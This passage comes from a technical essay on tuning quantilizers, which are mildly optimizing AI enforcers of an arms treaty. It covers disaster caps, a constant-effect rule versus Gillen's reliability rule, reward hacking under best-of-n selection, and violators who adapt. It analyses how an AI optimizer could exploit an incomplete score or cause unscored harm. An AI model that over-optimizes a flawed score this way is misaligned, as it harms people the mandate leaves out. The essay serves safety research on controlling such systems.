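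## How should the quantile change as the predictor improves?

An operator who installs a better estimator could reasonably keep the quantile the same, loosen it or tighten it, depending on the rule they follow. A cap on harm keeps it the same, because the cap doesn't depend on the estimator's accuracy. If the operator wants the enforcer's effect on outcomes to stay the same, they need to loosen the quantile. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen has proposed a rule that would tighten it.

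### Capping the chance of a disaster

Suppose the treaty states want to keep the chance of a certain kind of disaster below $\varepsilon$ over the enforcer's next $T$ decisions. Let $p$ be the share of official actions that cause such a disaster. By the $1/q$ bound, each decision causes one with probability at most $p/q$, and $T$ decisions together with probability at most $Tp/q$. This stays within the limit if

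$$q \ge \frac{pT}{\varepsilon}$$

If $p$ is one in 100 million, $T$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the quantile must be at least 0.1%. At ten decisions a day, 1,000 decisions take 100 days. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 1% for ten years requires a quantile of at least 3.7%, so a quantile that was safe enough for a trial may be far too selective for permanent use.

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the formula gives a quantile of 10, but a quantile cannot exceed 1. The officials have almost a 10% chance of causing the disaster in 1,000 decisions, so even imitating them exactly would exceed the limit. Operators would have to improve the base distribution first, for instance by removing the dangerous actions they can recognize.

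The cap also assumes that a single decision causes each disaster. Taylor imagined a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. Every trade is ordinary, but one particular series would encode a dangerous AI. Where harm can build up like this, $p$ has to refer to whole series of decisions.

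### Holding the effect constant

The cap gives the smallest acceptable quantile, and operators still have to choose one at or above it. They could decide how far the enforcer should move outcomes and pick the quantile that achieves this. In the normal model the shift is $\rho \times i$, so a target of $s$ standard deviations requires

$$i(q) = \frac{s}{\rho}$$

The table uses a target of one standard deviation. In the weapons project example, this means an average delay of eight months instead of the officials' six. The last column uses the earlier model of actions that expand the enforcer's power, in which one in 10,000 of the officials' actions is of this kind and serves the mandate 3 standard deviations better than an ordinary action.

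| Accuracy (ρ) | Quantile needed | Largest factor by which an action can become likelier | Expanding actions per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 62 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 3 |

If the operators instead left the quantile at 0.016 while accuracy rose from 0.4 to 0.95, the average delay would grow to 10.8 months and the enforcer would take 47 expanding actions. By loosening the quantile, they use the better forecasts to improve safety, keeping the average delay at eight months while cutting expanding actions to about a quarter of the original number.

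This rule is dangerous when the estimator is poor. At an accuracy of 0.2, shifting outcomes by one standard deviation requires a quantile below one in a million, which makes the enforcer nearly a maximizer. The cap on harm has to take priority in such cases. If the cap rules out quantiles below 0.001, the operators have to accept a shift of at most 0.67 standard deviations.

### Selecting harder when the score is more trustworthy

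Gillen's proposal ties the strength of selection to how well the score represents what people want. The easiest way into it is Taylor's simpler version in *Another view of quantilizers*, which LessWrong dates to January 2016. If the average gap between score and true value is at most $k$, and all of it is overrating of actions above the cut-off, the guaranteed value is

$$\text{average score of the top } q \;-\; \frac{k}{q}$$

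Letting in more candidates raises the guaranteed value as long as they score above it, just as a new player raises a team's average only by being better than it. The best quantile is therefore the one at which the cut-off score equals the guaranteed value. With bell-shaped scores, the best quantile is 10% when the average gap is 0.047 standard deviations, 1% when it is 0.0034, and 0.1% when it is 0.00028.

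Gillen replaces the single score with a model that gives a probability distribution over the value people might place on each action. He measures the model's reliability by its average surprise, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gives to the true value. Data held back from training provide an upper bound on the average surprise for ordinary human actions. Adding a constant makes every surprise non-negative, so the $1/q$ argument applies to surprise as it does to harm and limits the average surprise for the selected actions. Gillen then looks for the selection method that does best in the worst case this limit allows. A more reliable model rules out more bad possibilities, so the best method selects more strongly.

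In some of his examples the best rule isn't a quantilizer, because it also leaves out the very highest scores, where the estimates of value are too noisy. He has since added that someone who knew the exact distribution of the errors could calculate the best percentile and always choose it, but that small mistakes about the distribution can change that percentile a lot.

A reliability bound can also be much looser than the truth. Gillen made up the bound for his toy examples, setting it at more than ten times the actual loss. He based that margin on a program for reading handwritten digits, which had a published error bound of about 16% and a real error of about 1.8%. If the true gap would justify a 1% quantile, a bound nine times as large would justify only about 7%.

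One reader objected that people would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization than the rule permits, and would notice only after they had gone too far. Gillen accepted this but thought a quantile backed by a theory might be slightly harder to tamper with than one picked by hand. He also expected overrating to stay about the same as the score improves and selection tightens. This roughly holds in Taylor's simpler version, where the worst-case overrating at the best quantile is 0.47 standard deviations for a 10% quantilizer, 0.34 for 1% and 0.28 for 0.1%.

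### Better forecasts don't make a better mandate

This comparison of the two rules assumes that the mandate leaves nothing out, so the score differs from the true value only because of forecasting errors. The reliability column uses Taylor's version.

| Accuracy (ρ) | Quantile for a constant effect | Quantile from the reliability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
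| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The rules change the quantile in opposite directions because they guard against different dangers. The reliability rule guards against a score that misrepresents what people value. As the score becomes more faithful to those values, selecting more strongly for high scores gains more of what people want, so the rule permits stronger selection. The constant-effect rule guards against an enforcer that carries out an incomplete mandate too effectively.

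If the predictor improves but the mandate stays the same, the enforcer is in danger of pursuing its scored goal too effectively, because the hospital deaths still don't affect its score. In the earlier example, the officials' average unscored harm was as bad as losing 0.02 months of delay, or 0.01 standard deviations. Even with perfect forecasts, that harm would remain unscored, and the reliability rule would stop at a quantile of 2.6%.

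Operators would miss this if their held-out cases recorded only whether banned work stopped. A perfect estimator of that outcome would show no error, so under Gillen's reliability rule, they could pick the best action every time. To use the rule safely, they would need people to judge the cases on everything that matters, including the hospital.

A designer who wants the highest guaranteed overall value does have a reason to tighten the quantile as the predictor improves, because accuracy raises the benefit of a given quantile but not its worst-case harm. With an average harm worth 0.02 months, the best quantile falls from 7.5% at ρ = 0.3 to 2.9% at ρ = 0.9, and the guaranteed result rises from 6.9 to 9.4 months. But the tighter quantile also raises the worst-case harm, from 0.27 to 0.69 months' worth. To make this calculation, the designer has to know the officials' average harm and be willing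 to trade deaths in a hospital against months of delay.

The constant-effect rule seems the better default when only the predictor has improved, with the cap on harm as a lower limit on the quantile. Tightening the quantile makes more sense when the mandate has improved, for example because it now includes the hospital deaths.

### Measuring the effect

The constant-effect rule depends on the real shift in outcomes, which the formula may misestimate. Even when Carey gave his quantilizers exact scores, a smaller quantile raised the score in only two of his three tasks. In the third, pinball, he saw no clear trend.

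Operators could measure the shift with a randomized comparison. They would let the enforcer choose the action in a random half of new cases and carry out a random draw from the base distribution in the other half. With about 200 cases in each half, they would know the average shift to within 0.2 standard deviations, or less precisely if cases differ a lot. If the enforcer's true shift is one standard deviation, the test gives up two months of delay in each of the 200 cases without selection.

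Developers would have to repeat the test after every upgrade. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites work in which best-of-n performance depends on the number of samples, the accuracy of the reward model and the model that generates the candidates. A change in any of these makes an old test unreliable. Seemingly minor changes can matter too, as an altered input to Tulu-3 did in tests by Gui and colleagues.

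The results of a new test may take a year to arrive, because the outcome being measured is a delay of many months. Until then, it is safer to use a larger quantile. Suppose a new estimator has an accuracy of 0.95 in offline tests but only 0.8 on real cases. With a quantile of 0.35, the enforcer shifts outcomes by 0.84 standard deviations, a little less than the intended 1.0. If the operators had kept the old quantile of 0.016, the shift would be 2.0, twice what they intended, and they might not find out for a year.

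### Pass marks and limits on sampling

Operators can also make the score coarser, down to a pass or fail with a random pick among the passes, which limits selection however many candidates the enforcer draws. If the pass mark is in real units, such as "expected to delay the project by at least eight months", selection also loosens automatically as the predictor improves. At an accuracy of 0.4, calibrated forecasts stay close to the average, and only 0.6% of official actions reach the mark. At 0.95, the forecasts spread out and 15% reach it. The average delay from the chosen action then rises from 8.3 to 9.0 months, whereas it would rise to 11.4 if the quantile were fixed at 0.6%.

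A pass mark stops the enforcer from preferring an action that would delay the project by a year to one that just passes. It also works badly in hard cases. If only one official action in 100,000 passes, a search that continues until it finds one selects far more strongly than a 1% quantilizer. Operators could prevent this by having the enforcer use its top 1% whenever fewer than 1% of candidates pass. They would also have to check the estimator's calibration, because an overconfident estimator will pass actions that should fail.

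Limiting the number of candidates has very little downside if the enforcer keeps a fixed percentage of them. With a limit of 1,000, no action can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was before selection, even if someone cuts the shortlist to one candidate. An outside inspector can check the limit by counting draws in a log.

Operators can choose the limit by running an audit like the one by Gui and colleagues, which uses a single pool of candidates to show how best-of-n would have done at every n up to the pool's size. In the held-out tests on real reward models, a limit clearly helped in only 9 of 130 trials, so most such audits will probably show no clear benefit from a limit.

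HedgeTune, the procedure from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses similar data. One experiment used a reward model deliberately made wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With around 50 or more samples, a softer selection rule tuned with HedgeTune achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

They describe the tuning as a one-time calibration, which suits a fixed reward model better than an enforcer that is regularly upgraded. They also rely on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection increases, which fails for some estimators. Suppose actions in the bottom half of the ranking fail, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles succeed, those between the 90th and 99.9th fail, and the top 0.1% succeed. Best-of-3 then succeeds 61% of the time, best-of-45 about 5%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. A search for a flat point on this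 success curve could stop at the bottom of the dip. Gui and colleagues' weaker result, that the curve has no more turns than the relation between rank and outcome, allows for this case.

### What mildness costs against violators who adapt

Operators who hold the effect constant as the predictor improves give up stronger enforcement. With an accuracy of 0.95, a quantile of 0.35 delays projects by eight months on average, while a quantile of 0.016 would delay them by 10.8. Some groups might finish a weapon in the almost three extra months that the shorter delay leaves them.

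The gap grows when violators respond. Suppose they learn to split their orders among shell companies, and the estimator's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.5. At a quantile of 0.35, the average delay falls to 7.1 months. To restore the eight-month delay, the constant-effect rule requires a quantile of 0.058, which can make an action up to 17 times as likely, compared with 2.8 times before. The rule therefore tightens selection when the highest scores have become less reliable. Retraining the estimator on fresh cases would be safer, but the violators keep their advantage until retraining is finished.

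Enforcement can also weaken while the shift stays constant. If violators hide their work so well that officials' actions delay it by only four months on average, a shift of one standard deviation brings the delay to six. Getting back to eight takes a shift of two standard deviations, which means a quantile of 0.045 and a largest factor of 22 even with an accuracy of 0.95. The states would have to decide, preferably before a crisis, whether recovering the lost months is worth that much extra risk.

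Mild settings may achieve very little in some tasks. Even on the hopping task, where Carey's strictest quantilizer did well, those with quantiles of 0.1 or more did not improve substantially on imitation. Some goals are out of reach at any moderate setting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called for making violations orders of magnitude harder, but in the example here, a perfect estimator and a 1% quantile extend the average delay from six months to 11.3. An enforcer that stays close to officials' habits will hardly ever take actions that would stop a determined group if the officials themselves rarely take them.

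A penalty on unfamiliar candidates, like the one Yu and colleagues used, limits the damage from a bad score without reducing the number of samples. It could backfire against inventive violators, since the right response to a new trick may well be one that officials have rarely tried.

Mildness does make an enforcer harder for adapting violators to anticipate. They can prepare more easily for the ten actions in the top 1% of 1,000 candidates than for the 350 in the top 35%. A milder enforcer's estimator may therefore stay accurate for longer, though nobody seems to have measured how large this benefit is.

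### Harms too rare to count

The cap on harm depends on $p$, the rate at which officials' decisions cause disasters, which the worked case set at one in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require a record of about 300 million decisions without a disaster. Drawing candidates from the model that imitates officials is much faster, but someone still has to judge whether each candidate would cause a disaster. If people can reliably recognize the dangerous ones, they can remove them directly. Sampling therefore helps least with the harms nobody has thought of, which are the main reason for using a quantilizer.

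Watching the enforcer itself is also too slow. A 1% limit on the chance of a disaster over 1,000 decisions means at most one disaster in 100,000 decisions, and confirming that takes about 300,000 decisions without one. At ten decisions a day, this would take 82 years, and the count would restart with each new estimator.

For known kinds of harm, a more useful measurement is the share of harmful plans that score above the enforcer's cut-off. Operators could write 200 plans for district-wide power cuts, add them to a test file and score them, without carrying out any plan or waiting for a rare event. In the earlier model of power cuts, about 6% of the plans would clear a 1% cut-off with an estimator whose accuracy is 0.3, and about 67% with one whose accuracy is 0.95. Before installing the upgrade, operators could divide that share by the quantile to get the factor by which selection makes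 power cuts more likely. The test would miss any harm that nobody thought to put in the file, and for that operators have only the $1/q$ bound and a guess at $p$.
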